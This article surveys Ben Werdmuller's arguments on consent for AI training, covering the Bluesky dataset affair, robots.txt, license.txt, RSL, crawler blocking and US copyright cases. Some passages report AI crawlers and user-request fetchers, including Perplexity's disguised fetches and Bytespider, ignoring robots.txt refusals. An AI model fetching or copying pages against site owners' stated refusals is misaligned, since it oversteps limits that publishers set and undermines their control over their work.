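# Ben Werdmuller on AI training data, scraping and copyright

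## Who Ben Werdmuller is and why he says AI training needs consent

Ben Werdmuller is a technologist who writes about the internet, media and society on his blog, Werd I/O. Since 2023 he has argued there that people who publish on the web should decide whether AI vendors, the companies that build and sell generative AI models, may train on their work, and should be able to charge for it. He began by building websites for local news in 1995, according to his biographical page, *About Ben Werdmuller*, and later wrote Elgg, an open source social networking platform that governments, charities and large companies used. The 19th (2022), a nonprofit newsroom that employed him as chief technology officer, also lists his work on the community platform Known and as a senior engineer at Medium. He then ran technology at ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, until the end of July 2026, when he announced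 in *My next experiment* (2026) that he was leaving for a journalism fellowship at Stanford. His career gives him a stake in both open publishing and control over copying, because the software he built puts people's writing where any person or program can read it, and the newsrooms he worked for depend on writing that AI vendors would like to copy.

### How a web page becomes training data

Collecting web data for AI training starts with a crawler, a program that loads a page, saves a copy and follows its links to more pages. Some vendors run their own crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), for example, lists Anthropic's ClaudeBot as a crawler that gathers public web data for the Claude models. Developers can also use a ready-made collection from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web every month and publishes the results. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic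 all openly acknowledge scraping the web, which means copying it in bulk by machine, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

The developer then turns the copies into a dataset by stripping out menus and code, discarding duplicates and junk, and adding text from other sources. During training, the model predicts each small piece of this text from the pieces before it. When a prediction is inaccurate, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. After enough text, the weights capture the statistical patterns of the writing and sometimes whole passages. Deleting the original page afterward doesn't change the model, which is one reason arguments about consent focus on the moment of copying.

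### A million Bluesky posts

Werdmuller set out his case for consent at length in November 2024, after a dataset of public Bluesky posts appeared online for use in AI training. Bluesky is a social network that publishes every post in one open feed, the "firehose", so that outside developers can build on it. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reported that on 26 November Daniel van Strien uploaded a million public posts from that feed to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Van Strien worked there as a machine learning librarian. On his project page, he suggested using the posts to train and test language models or to study how people post and reply, and ruled out impersonation and automated posting.

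The dataset showed who had written each post and when, according to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*. Hundreds of users objected. Van Strien took the posts down on 27 November and apologized, writing that he had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

Werdmuller published his post on the affair, *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, the same day. He agreed with the apology, writing, "It was a violation of community norms even if it wasn't a legal violation."

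Werdmuller wrote that a significant number of Bluesky's users had left X (formerly Twitter) because it trained AI models on their posts, and that many were aghast that anyone could build a training set from Bluesky too. He saw a big difference between the companies, because X trains on its users' posts for its own profit, while Bluesky trains no model on them and was looking for a way to let users tell outsiders whether they consent. But the result may be similar for the person who wrote the post, since in both cases somebody else may profit from a model trained on it. Mastodon, a network spread over thousands of separate servers, is harder to copy only because it has no central point from which to collect everything. So Werdmuller attributed the problem to the web itself and to the practice of building datasets from whatever is public.

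The obvious reply at the time was that Bluesky had never hidden any of this. *The trouble with openness* (2024), a blog post from the same day, grants that the company had been clear from the start but adds that nobody signing up cares about the system's architecture. That seems right, and it supports Werdmuller's argument, because a fact in the developer documentation is weak evidence that a user agreed to anything.

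### The "bait and switch"

Werdmuller extends his argument from Bluesky to the rest of the web through the example of search engines. Website owners want people to find their pages, so they have generally let search crawlers copy them without a contract. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid crawler access, publishers tolerated crawlers because they got traffic in return. Then, by Werdmuller's account, companies used the same access to gather material for models that generate new content, which can replace the pages it came from. He calls this "a bait and switch that wiped away decades of built-up trust". Owners had agreed only to be found, and leaving their pages open doesn't show that they agreed to supply material for a substitute.

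Taken literally, the charge fits some companies much better than others. Most leading AI companies use separate crawlers for search and for training, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 report from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web and sells tools for controlling crawlers. The exception is Google, which uses one crawler for both search and AI products. Google supplies about 88% of the referral traffic that websites receive, so few sites can realistically block it. That is close to what Werdmuller describes. OpenAI had no search engine when it built its first models. It collected pages that their owners had left open for their own benefit and that of other companies. "Bait" also suggests a plan, and there's little reason to think search companies had one in the 1990s.

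A more modest principle still holds, that permission given for one purpose doesn't carry over to another, even if nobody lied. Applying it depends on when a page was published, because someone who puts up an open page in December 2026 knows that vendors may train on it and can't claim to have been misled. If she hasn't consented, it is because she has no dependable way to refuse while staying visible.

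The principle also can't rely on the example of search engines in the case that prompted the post. Van Strien used a feed that Bluesky had built for developers. If anything went wrong, it was that what the feed allowed didn't match what users thought they had signed up for.

### Who gains and who pays

The first of Werdmuller's two further arguments is about money. In *Fighting bots is fighting humans* (June 2024), he responded to the writer Molly White, who feared that websites would fight off AI scrapers in ways that hurt human readers. He mostly shared her worry and opposed login walls, CAPTCHAs and paywalls. He was also inclined to let through an AI agent that fetches a page to answer someone's question, since such an agent may be just another browser. But he objected to training, in which he wrote that vendors copy work outside its licence and without the author's knowledge, and "often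 the people whose work is being taken are living on a shoestring" while very large corporations make a fortune.

The money argument explains why the practice angers him more than it shows that consent is required. A rule based on that argument would protect a struggling blogger but not a rich media group, and it would hardly apply to van Strien, who gave his dataset away. The consent principle of November 2024 covers all of them, so it needs a justification that doesn't depend on money.

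His second argument is that the crawling itself burdens the sites being crawled. In April 2025 the web developer Jeremy Keith compared AI crawlers to a distributed denial of service attack, in which machines flood a site with requests until it fails. Werdmuller (2025) took up the point in *Denial*, arguing that vendors were creating enormous traffic for "resource-strapped services" without the financial support that a real reader might bring. "It is, in a very real sense, strip-mining the internet," he wrote. He said the fault lay with vendors acting badly and had little to do with the technology behind language models.

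Crawlers cost websites more than readers do because of caching. Large sites keep copies of their popular pages on servers close to their readers, and these servers answer most human requests cheaply. A crawler working through a whole site requests pages that almost nobody reads. The cache has no copy of them, so the site's main server has to respond. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, Wildani and Ahmad, who studied this at Cloudflare with researchers at ETH Zurich, found a clear drop in the share of requests that one cache server could answer once AI crawlers joined the traffic, though they called the effect "still relatively limited". Some individual sites have been affected much more. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports in *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* that its bandwidth use has grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Of the 43 museums, libraries,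 archives and similar institutions that Weinberg (2025) surveyed for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, 39 reported a recent increase in traffic, according to NISO's *Of AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025).

PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) gives figures from August 2026, based on a week of logs from a small site, a database of American philanthropists with 1.5 million profile pages. The owner says he built the database by scraping public documents. The server sent out 1.28 million full pages, while the site's visitor statistics recorded 5,977 page views, or about one for every 214 pages served. The owner can't say how many of the remaining requests came from AI companies, and many evidently came from marketing tools and anonymous networks in China, so the share due to AI training is unknown. Among the crawlers that Cloudflare can sort by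 purpose, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

The cost argument is probably the easiest of Werdmuller's arguments to accept, because even somebody who thinks that all public text is free for training can agree that a vendor shouldn't knock a library offline to get it. But for the same reason, it can't establish a right to consent. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles, and its bandwidth problem would remain even if every editor were happy for their work to train AI. A vendor could also crawl a site slowly and politely, at almost no cost to the site, without asking for consent.

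### The freedom to learn

Some defenders of training accept that vendors copy without asking but deny that they need to ask. Perault (2026) makes this case in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. He argues that anyone who can lawfully access information may read it, analyse it and build on it. Publishers can choose whether to post a page or put it behind a paywall, but readers then decide how to use what they can access, just as a book publisher can't enforce a notice that forbids summaries. He also argues that search engines could not have existed if they had needed to negotiate with each website. Perault adds that a permission rule would hurt startups most, since they can't afford to negotiate licences, and would also restrict researchers and archives.

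This does expose a gap in Werdmuller's argument. He is right that publishing a page isn't agreement to every use of it, but many uses, such as quoting a sentence or counting the words on a page, never needed agreement. He therefore needs to explain why training requires permission, and the best reason in his posts concerns the output. Unlike a person who learns from an article, a model trained on it becomes a product that can answer millions of readers in the article's place.

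Perault's own history of search gives this reason some support. He says robots.txt, the voluntary file in which a site tells crawlers where they may go, lasted because publishers and search engines wanted compatible things. Publishers wanted to be found, and search engines sent them readers. Crawling for training sends no readers back, by design, as *terms.txt* points out. Perault expects AI products to bring traffic in other ways, and perhaps they will, but so far they seem to bring little. In June 2026 PatronView's owner measured 35,000 pages crawled by Anthropic for every visitor that Claude sent. PatronView is one obscure database, but Anthropic's ratio across Cloudflare's whole network was still in the thousands that month.

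Perault also relies on *X v. Bright Data*, in which a court refused to enforce X's terms of use against a company that collected public posts. The court said the terms threatened to give X "free rein to decide, on any basis, who can collect and use data". The ruling weakens Werdmuller's position less than it might seem to, because the court was worried about a platform controlling posts it doesn't own, and he wants the people who wrote them to decide. Perault also says that individual users should have controls over how their data is used, but he would let vendors choose whether to comply, while Werdmuller would make an author's refusal binding.

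Under the law as Werdmuller described it in 2024, the answer might well have been "only rude". He did not claim van Strien had broken any law, and noted that vendors were defending their data collection as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. European privacy law may be stricter. Neil Brown, a lawyer consulted by 404 Media, said that personal data does not become "fair game" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, once someone has made it public. But he also said that handling the data of people in the EU doesn't by itself bring a collector under that law. Privacy law also covers personal data rather than an author's control over an essay.

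Werdmuller's argument about the Bluesky affair rests mainly on community norms. He describes a clash between the culture of AI developers, who commonly take whatever they can read, and that of the open social networks, where consent and authors' rights are central. The networks' norms do allow some collecting. 404 Media reported that researchers had earlier used 235 million Bluesky posts to study disinformation, but had anonymized the posts and told people how to have theirs excluded.

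The norm worked on van Strien, who was known by name, had an employer and evidently cared what Bluesky's users thought, but it worked on few others. Within about a week other people had published datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts. Whoever published the last one used a joke username and told objectors in the description not to post if they didn't want to be recorded. According to *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, users also put Hugging Face staff and other AI researchers on blocklists, which punished the people most likely to listen. In his post of 27 November, Werdmuller had already asked for legislation that would make an author's refusal binding.

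## Telling AI crawlers what they may do: robots.txt, license.txt and the case for binding rules

A law that made refusals binding would need some way for a website to refuse that a crawler can read. The usual way is robots.txt, a plain text file that sits at the same address on every site. A cooperative crawler loads it before any other page and looks for rules that apply to it. These two lines ask GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI, to stay away:

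```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line of a robots.txt rule names the crawler, and the second lists the pages it should avoid. A slash alone means the whole site. If no rule applies to a crawler, it can take everything.

Werdmuller has two complaints about robots.txt. The first, from July 2023, is that it controls access but not use. He was responding to a Mastodon post by Dare Obasanjo, who wanted to tell companies to "crawl my site only to provide search results not train your LLM", which robots.txt has no way to express. If a company uses one crawler for both search and AI, as Google does, a site that blocks it also drops out of search. Google has since added a partial fix. If a site disallows the token "Google-Extended", which no actual crawler uses as its name, Google keeps the site's pages out of Gemini's training but still lists them in search. But Liu, Luo and colleagues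 (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, note that each company decides what its own token means and can change the meaning.

The second complaint is that nobody has to obey robots.txt. In June 2024 the blogger Robb Knight found that Perplexity, an AI search company, was ignoring the file and loading pages with a browser that didn't identify itself. The requests also seemed to come from outside Perplexity's published addresses, so he couldn't block them by address either. Werdmuller guessed that Perplexity identified itself when crawling for training data and hid its identity only when fetching pages to answer users' questions, but he didn't think this excused it. He called robots.txt "a handshake agreement at best" and argued that only legal rules with real consequences would restrain these companies. He used the phrase again that November in *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the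 open web*.

### License.txt

Werdmuller's answer to the first complaint was a file that sets rules for uses as well as crawlers. In *Licensing site content using a text file* (2023), he called it license.txt and suggested four uses: "archive" for services like the Internet Archive, "search" for search engines, "model" for AI training and "republish" for reuse elsewhere. Each use gets its own "Allow" and "Disallow" lines. His sample file begins like this:

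```
Use: archive, search
Allow: /
Disallow: /admin

Use: model
Disallow: /
```

An archive's crawler would be allowed to copy everything outside the /admin folder, but a training crawler would not be allowed to copy anything. A company that uses one crawler for both search and training could put the pages in its search index but would have to leave them out of its training data, which is what Obasanjo had asked for.

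A site owner can attach terms to the "republish" permission. The rest of the sample lets anyone republish the pages in one folder non-commercially under a Creative Commons licence, and links to a commercial licence for the whole site. Because a crawler has to know where to look for such a file, Werdmuller also wanted a tag in each page's header listing the page's permitted uses. If the tag lists only "archive" and "search", the owner hasn't given permission for training.

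That last rule reverses robots.txt, which allows crawling unless a site refuses it. The difference would matter a great deal, because people seldom change a default. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, though 75% of those artists said they would be likely to use it after reading a short explanation. But of 293 artists' sites on Squarespace, a hosting company with a single button for refusing AI crawlers, only 49 had switched it on. Some of the other owners may not mind, but many probably never saw the button. Nearly all of their work is available for training under an opt-out rule but would be off limits under Werdmuller's.

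He didn't explain how a crawler should treat a site with no license.txt. If a missing file also means no permission, search engines would have to drop most of the web until site owners wrote one, so the rule would need an exception for uses that people already accept.

### RSL and the October 2026 signal

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is similar to license.txt but lets sites set prices. The nonprofit RSL Collective launched it on 10 September 2025 and published version 1.0 that December. It adds machine-readable terms to robots.txt. According to the law firm Crowell's guide *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* (2025), a site can offer its pages for free, for credit, by subscription, or for a fee each time a company crawls a page or a model uses it in an answer. A site can also require a licence token, a digital proof that the crawler's operator has accepted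 the terms. The Collective also offers to license its members' work as a group. Werdmuller's 2023 sample allowed republication for a fee but prohibited training. RSL lets owners sell training rights as well, and by November 2024 he also wanted the right to do so.

Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Ziff Davis, which all have content to sell, backed RSL at its launch. TechSpot reported at the time that no AI company had agreed to the terms, and no major vendor appears to have announced since then that it will. Crowell describes RSL as largely a request, because a site can't block a crawler that rejects the terms without help from the network that delivers its pages. Like robots.txt, RSL relies on vendors to comply voluntarily, but complying with it would cost them more.

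The vendors have since agreed to something narrower. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honour a single shared refusal in robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives the format:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a use where a crawler's name would normally go. It closely resembles Werdmuller's "Use: model" from three years earlier, but has the opposite default, because a site that adds nothing hasn't refused. None of the four companies had said by then that it was reading the signal. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI promised only "the coming months", and Anthropic had begun work but gave no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the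 scheme a "voluntary effort".

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal is one Anthropic engineer's draft and has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. She adds that it might become the standard anyway if the four largest search and AI providers adopt it. She regrets that the proposal has no matching category for search, and reports that an IETF working group is still arguing over how to define uses outside training, such as fetching a page to answer a question. License.txt had a search category, but it had no category for fetches either.

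The signal builds on only one of the four measures Werdmuller listed in November 2024, after the Bluesky affair. Two others came from Spawning, a company led in part by the artist Holly Herndon. Its Do Not Train registry, which lists works whose owners don't want them used for training, already had more than 1.5 billion entries. Werdmuller noted that the makers of several models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, had respected it. Spawning's other tool, ai.txt, works like robots.txt except that a developer's software checks it when downloading an image or other media. An owner can therefore change her mind even after somebody has put the work's address in a dataset.

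Neither tool has become the common way to opt out. Werdmuller (2026) wrote on 5 November, in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, that "almost nobody" is using exclusion standards made for AI. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by IPTC, a news industry standards body, recommends thirteen separate techniques to publishers who want to opt out, which gives some idea of the confusion.

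The remaining measure was a standard for individual users, because robots.txt applies to a whole site and members of a social network may disagree about what crawlers may do. The October signal can set different rules for different folders, so a network could in principle list the profile of everyone who refuses. But a robots.txt file can hold only a limited number of rules, and someone who collects posts from Bluesky's feed, as van Strien did, never loads the file.

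### Which crawlers obey

In research for the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, Liu and colleagues tested how well AI crawlers obey robots.txt. They built two small websites, one whose robots.txt disallowed all crawlers and one whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers by name, and logged every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed, including those that gather training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but didn't obey it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once and didn't read the file.

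Compliance was much worse when crawlers fetched pages at a user's request. The researchers asked apps in ChatGPT's store to open pages on the test sites and traced the visits to 23 crawlers run by outside companies. One read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never loaded it. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed robots.txt in the tests, but OpenAI has since dropped its commitment to do so for ChatGPT-User, according to the trade site PPC Land. Fox (2026) likewise wrote in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* in October 2026 that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers, while most fetchers that act for a user ignore it.

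So crawlers follow robots.txt most reliably in the kind of crawling that Werdmuller minds most. This weakens his second complaint, but the researchers could recognize only crawlers that gave a name, so they would have missed a training crawler that a company had disguised. The two test sites also held only some basic text, which gave companies little reason to break the rules. In his November 2026 post, Werdmuller wrote that bots ignore robots.txt in 30% or more of cases, which is compatible with the study if the figure includes fetches for users.

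Many individuals can't edit their own robots.txt. Liu and colleagues looked at more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that most were on hosting services that don't allow it. Large publishers can edit theirs. Among 40,455 popular sites, between 12% and 14% of the largest disallowed at least one AI crawler by late 2024, against 8% to 10% of the rest. Some publishers were using these rules to bargain. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites dropped their rules against GPTBot, and many of these belonged to publishers that had signed deals with OpenAI.

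### Blocking

A site that doesn't trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can refuse to send them the page. Its server, or a company like Cloudflare that sits between the server and the visitor, checks each request for a crawler's name, address or behaviour and returns an error if it finds a match. In July 2024, Cloudflare began letting sites do this with one click, free of charge. Werdmuller called it "really neat", because it made blocking "a choice about the principles, not any kind of technical considerations". He added that not every site uses Cloudflare, and that some avoid it because of how it has dealt with white supremacist content.

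When Liu and colleagues tested the button, it blocked 17 AI crawlers. Only 107 of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine had turned it on. Weiss and colleagues report that Cloudflare changed the default in July 2025 and now blocks training crawlers on new domains unless the owner objects. This puts Werdmuller's rule, that a site owner who has said nothing has not given permission, into effect on part of the web without a new law. Also in July, Cloudflare began testing a third option besides allowing or blocking crawlers, which is to charge them. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains that a crawler requesting a page gets a "payment required" response with a price, and receives the page once it agrees to pay.

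Blocking has the same problem with Google as robots.txt, so publishers who want to appear in search without being used for training still have to request this through Google-Extended. Blocking also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the blocking service. Werdmuller seems to have grown more worried about this, warning in November 2026 that many of the tools publishers now use to protect themselves could become "centralized and monopolistic".

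### Training crawls and fetches for a reader

In June 2024 Werdmuller opposed login walls and was inclined to let AI tools fetch pages to answer a reader's question. This seems inconsistent with his criticism of Perplexity the same month, which was about that kind of fetch. The two views are compatible if he was objecting to Perplexity disguising its fetches, and he did object to the "subterfuge" of AI companies that hide what their programs are.

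The dispute came back in 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity about the sites, which it described in detail. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argued that the accusation confused bulk collection with a person asking a tool to look at a page. Its writer, who isn't training a model, checks his articles by giving an editing tool his list of sources, but the tool won't open those from the *New York Times*. He also fears that if sites win the right to refuse every tool that comes between them and a reader, they could block the software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

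Techdirt seems right about the purpose of the fetch, and Werdmuller's own distinction supports that view. But the distinction is harder to defend than it was in 2024. The best reason for requiring consent to training was that readers could get answers from a model instead of visiting the article. An assistant that fetches and summarizes the article also replaces the visit, perhaps more directly. If that is why training requires consent, many of these fetches require it too.

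Werdmuller's blog has an llms.txt file, an index of its pages in a form that language models can easily read. The file is weak evidence of his views, because Ghost, the blog's publishing system, may create it by default. It also doesn't grant permission to train on the blog. He licenses the blog's text for non-commercial reuse, with credit and on the same terms.

### The Internet Archive

The harm from blocking is clearest at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit whose Wayback Machine saves copies of web pages so people can see earlier versions. In 2025 Reddit began to block its crawler, fearing that AI companies would take Reddit's posts from the archive instead of paying for them. News publishers followed. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive* (Lozo, 2026) reports that 241 sites were blocking the crawler by April 2026, including those of 23 news organizations.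 Some of these newsrooms use the archive in their own reporting. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, replied that it has controls against large-scale extraction, and more than 100 media workers signed a letter supporting it.

License.txt seems suited to this case because a newspaper could allow "archive" and refuse "model", but it would not have reassured the publishers, who were worried about what happens after the archive has its copy. An AI vendor that collects articles from the Wayback Machine never visits the newspaper's site, so it never sees the license.txt there. The same problem arises with Common Crawl, which could fairly call itself an archive even though many developers train on its collection. The archive could pass along the newspaper's terms with each saved page, but it would again be relying on others to follow them voluntarily.

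### Making a refusal binding

In November 2024 Werdmuller called for legislation "to make these measures binding instead of opt-in", so that vendors could no longer choose whether to comply. He argued that this wouldn't stifle innovation, because plenty of content is available and many authors do consent. Whether he is right depends heavily on how the law treats sites that state no preference. A law that enforced only explicit refusals would leave most of the web open to training, but one that required explicit permission, as license.txt does, would limit vendors to sites that volunteer, which may be an unusual group. Liu and colleagues found just 79 popular sites that expressly invited GPTBot, including right-wing misinformation sites and shops hoping for traffic.

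The European Union already has a version of the milder rule. According to the preamble to its AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models need authorization for text and data mining from owners who have expressly reserved their rights "in an appropriate manner". The Act doesn't specify which manner is appropriate, so a vendor can dispute whether a given file counts. A separate, voluntary code of practice partly addresses this. According to Cooper, most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it, committing themselves to follow machine-readable preferences.

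By June 2026, Britain's competition regulator had imposed a binding requirement on Google, which began testing a switch that lets sites opt out of AI features in search, PPC Land reports. Google had told the regulator in March that it was developing such controls, so it is unclear how much the order achieved. Still, this is the kind of pressure Werdmuller had in mind, and the regulator applied it to the one company that websites can't realistically block.

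Liu and colleagues note that Japan and Singapore, by contrast, have changed their copyright laws to permit more copying for data analysis, so a refusal that binds a vendor in Paris might have no force in Tokyo. Unlike a text file, though, a law could deal with the archive problem within its borders by forbidding vendors to train on a refused article wherever they found the copy. That would be difficult to enforce because website owners can't see what went into a model, so the law would probably also have to make vendors disclose their sources.

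## Whether training on copyrighted work is theft

In the United States, whether AI vendors need permission to copy work for training depends mostly on fair use. Judges weigh four main factors, which OpenAI lists in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*: the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use has a better chance if it is "transformative", which roughly means doing something new with the work instead of offering a replacement for it. Judges have no formula for combining these factors. In June 2025, two judges on the same California court ruled for AI vendors on training, but for very different reasons.

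### The case he made in 2023

In August 2023 the *New York Times* was considering suing OpenAI. Werdmuller predicted in *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl* that a suit like this by the *Times* or another publisher would set an important precedent, and he expected the publishers to win.

He gave his reasons that November, in *AI companies have all kinds of arguments against paying for copyrighted content* (2023). He argued that a model isn't like a person reading a book, because it is "a software system training itself on commercial information", and that a person would also have had to pay for the book. He added that a vendor has no right to operate without paying just because its business wouldn't work otherwise. On 27 December, the day the *Times* sued, Werdmuller repeated the point about payment in *The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft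 for copyright infringement* (2023), and added that he would end up in court if he published large portions of *Times* stories under his own byline.

Werdmuller's comparison of a model with a reader is true but incomplete, because he doesn't identify which difference between them makes the copying wrong. The two California judges later disagreed about this. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, thought authors who complained about competing books from a model might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the analogy because a single person with a model can produce countless competing books. Chhabria's answer fills the gap in Werdmuller's argument, but whether the copying is wrong then depends on its effect on the market for books.

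Courts have been more receptive to the point about payment, but it supports less than Werdmuller wanted. A reader who pays for her copy of a book owes the author nothing more for what she learns from it. By the same standard, a vendor would only have to buy one copy of each book, which is much cheaper than the licensing agreements he expected vendors to sign. The point also gives no reason to pay people who, like him, publish web pages that anyone can read for free.

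Werdmuller was also right about business models, but his point only rebuts a bad excuse. If training is fair use, a vendor owes nothing even if it could afford to pay. The US Justice Department relied partly on a version of that excuse when it backed OpenAI on 1 September 2026. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026), the department argued that a ruling against fair use would suppress innovation and weaken American competitiveness. Werdmuller's reply answers that argument, but not the department's other argument that training is fair under existing doctrine.

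### The Intercept's different claim

In March 2024 Werdmuller posted a short note on Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024). He said he had missed that The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, unlike the *Times*, weren't suing over infringement. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing information such as an article's title and author to hide copying. American publishers generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement. Fortune (2024) explained that the *Times* could register its material in bulk because it has a print edition, while online-only outlets could not. The DMCA let them sue without registering, with damages of at least $2,500 for each violation.

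Werdmuller didn't say whether he thought the claim would succeed. A judge dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's suit that November because they hadn't shown any concrete harm. But on 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived it. Raw Story (2026) reports that the court accepted its argument that extracting the text of each article, as OpenAI allegedly did to strip the information, involved unauthorized copying, a harm courts have long recognized. The ruling lets the outlet amend its complaint but doesn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

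In September, another appeals court rejected a related claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The programmers who sued alleged that AI coding tools had reproduced their code without credit. Judge Miller and two colleagues reasoned that such a tool creates a new work that never carried the programmer's name, so it hasn't removed the name. They declined to consider whether developers remove names while preparing training data, as Raw Story alleges.

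### What changed in September 2026

The *Seattle Times* and *Newsday* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 4 September 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the newspapers accuse the companies of scraping their websites, including paywalled articles, to train and run products that reproduce or closely paraphrase their reporting. Werdmuller responded within days with *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*.

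His view of training had almost reversed. In 2023 he had criticised vendors because software was doing the learning. He now wrote that a model performs "statistical analysis on source material", and that people need to remain free to analyse creative work and to index it, as search engines do. He also accepted a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that a broader copyright law would threaten free expression. He no longer sided so readily with publishers, writing that the two newspapers were protecting corporate interests and that "no industry deserves to exist for its own sake". He did not predict who would win.

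Werdmuller still condemned output that copies an article exactly or approximately, which he called plagiarism. He still thought vendors should get their copies honestly, and he called material obtained illegally or outside its licence "unambiguous theft". He was also as angry as before that very rich companies were profiting from the work of people with few resources.

The charge of theft depends on the words "outside its licence", but a copyright licence matters only for uses that need permission. Werdmuller's own blog, for example, has a licence that allows only non-commercial reuse. If training is fair use, a vendor that trains on the blog doesn't need the licence and hasn't broken it. Calling this theft therefore assumes that training isn't fair use, which is the question in dispute. The charge makes more sense when a vendor gets past a paywall, as the two newspapers allege.

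His new view also makes it harder to justify the binding refusals he asked for in 2024. If people must remain free to analyse creative work, a law can't let every author forbid it. He could reply that the law should apply only to companies that build commercial generative models, not to search engines or researchers. That distinction seems reasonable, but he doesn't make it in the post, and "statistical analysis" describes what all of them do.

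### Market dilution

EFF was warning about market dilution, the argument that training isn't fair use if the model's output floods the market for the kind of work it was trained on. Judges usually ask whether a copy takes sales from the original. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* criticizes the office for adopting the broader test and explains the difference with Julia Quinn's Bridgerton novels. Suppose a model trains on one of them, among millions of other works, and somebody uses the model to write romance novels. Quinn may lose readers even if none of the new books copies hers. Under market dilution, that loss counts against the company that trained the model.

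EFF (2026) objects that copyright "punishes infringement, not competition". It argues that nobody owns a genre or a style, and that publishers would gain a veto over any expression that might compete with theirs if courts count losses from books that copy nothing. Werdmuller quoted this passage and called it "a genuine problem". He worried that the law might give new powers to others while stopping some billionaires from strip-mining culture, and named Disney as a company that would benefit.

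The veto would be narrower than EFF suggests. Fair use comes up only when somebody has copied a work, so the rule would restrict training but wouldn't affect a novelist who reads Quinn and writes a rival romance. Companies with large catalogues could then decide who gets to build models, which is still a good reason to worry, and probably the one that matters most to Werdmuller.

Much of market dilution's prominence comes from Chhabria's ruling in the Meta case. Chhabria took the theory seriously, but Meta won because the authors suing it hadn't presented evidence that its use of their books affected the market for those books. The law professor Matthew Sag notes that Chhabria's discussion of the theory wasn't necessary to the decision and that he wrote it without hearing arguments on the point. The Justice Department has since called his analysis of market harm "deeply flawed".

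The newsrooms don't need to rely entirely on the dilution argument, because they also argue that chatbots replace their articles directly. Thurrott's *Newsday and The Seattle Times Sue OpenAI and Microsoft* quotes their complaint that AI products "substitute for a visit to newsday.com or seattletimes.com". EFF wrote in a January 2026 post that courts should ask whether training is "transformative and non-substitutive", which leaves room for this kind of claim. So Werdmuller could accept everything EFF says about dilution and still support the lawsuits. The newsrooms' harder problem is that copyright doesn't protect facts. A chatbot that retells a story's facts in new words may draw readers away from the paper without copying anything the paper owns.

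### The Anthropic ruling and the $1.5 billion

Werdmuller used the Anthropic settlement to argue that the company's wrong was in how it got its books, and he is right about the main point. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate libraries, and had bought and scanned millions more. Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the lawfully acquired books was "quintessentially transformative" and fair use, but that downloading and keeping the pirated copies was not fair use.

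Anthropic settled that August, before any trial over the piracy. The case covered 482,460 books, and the law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately infringed, so the company could in theory have owed $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion (Werdmuller wrote "billions") and to destroy the pirated libraries. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives authors no say over future training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic can buy a book once and train on it without asking permission.

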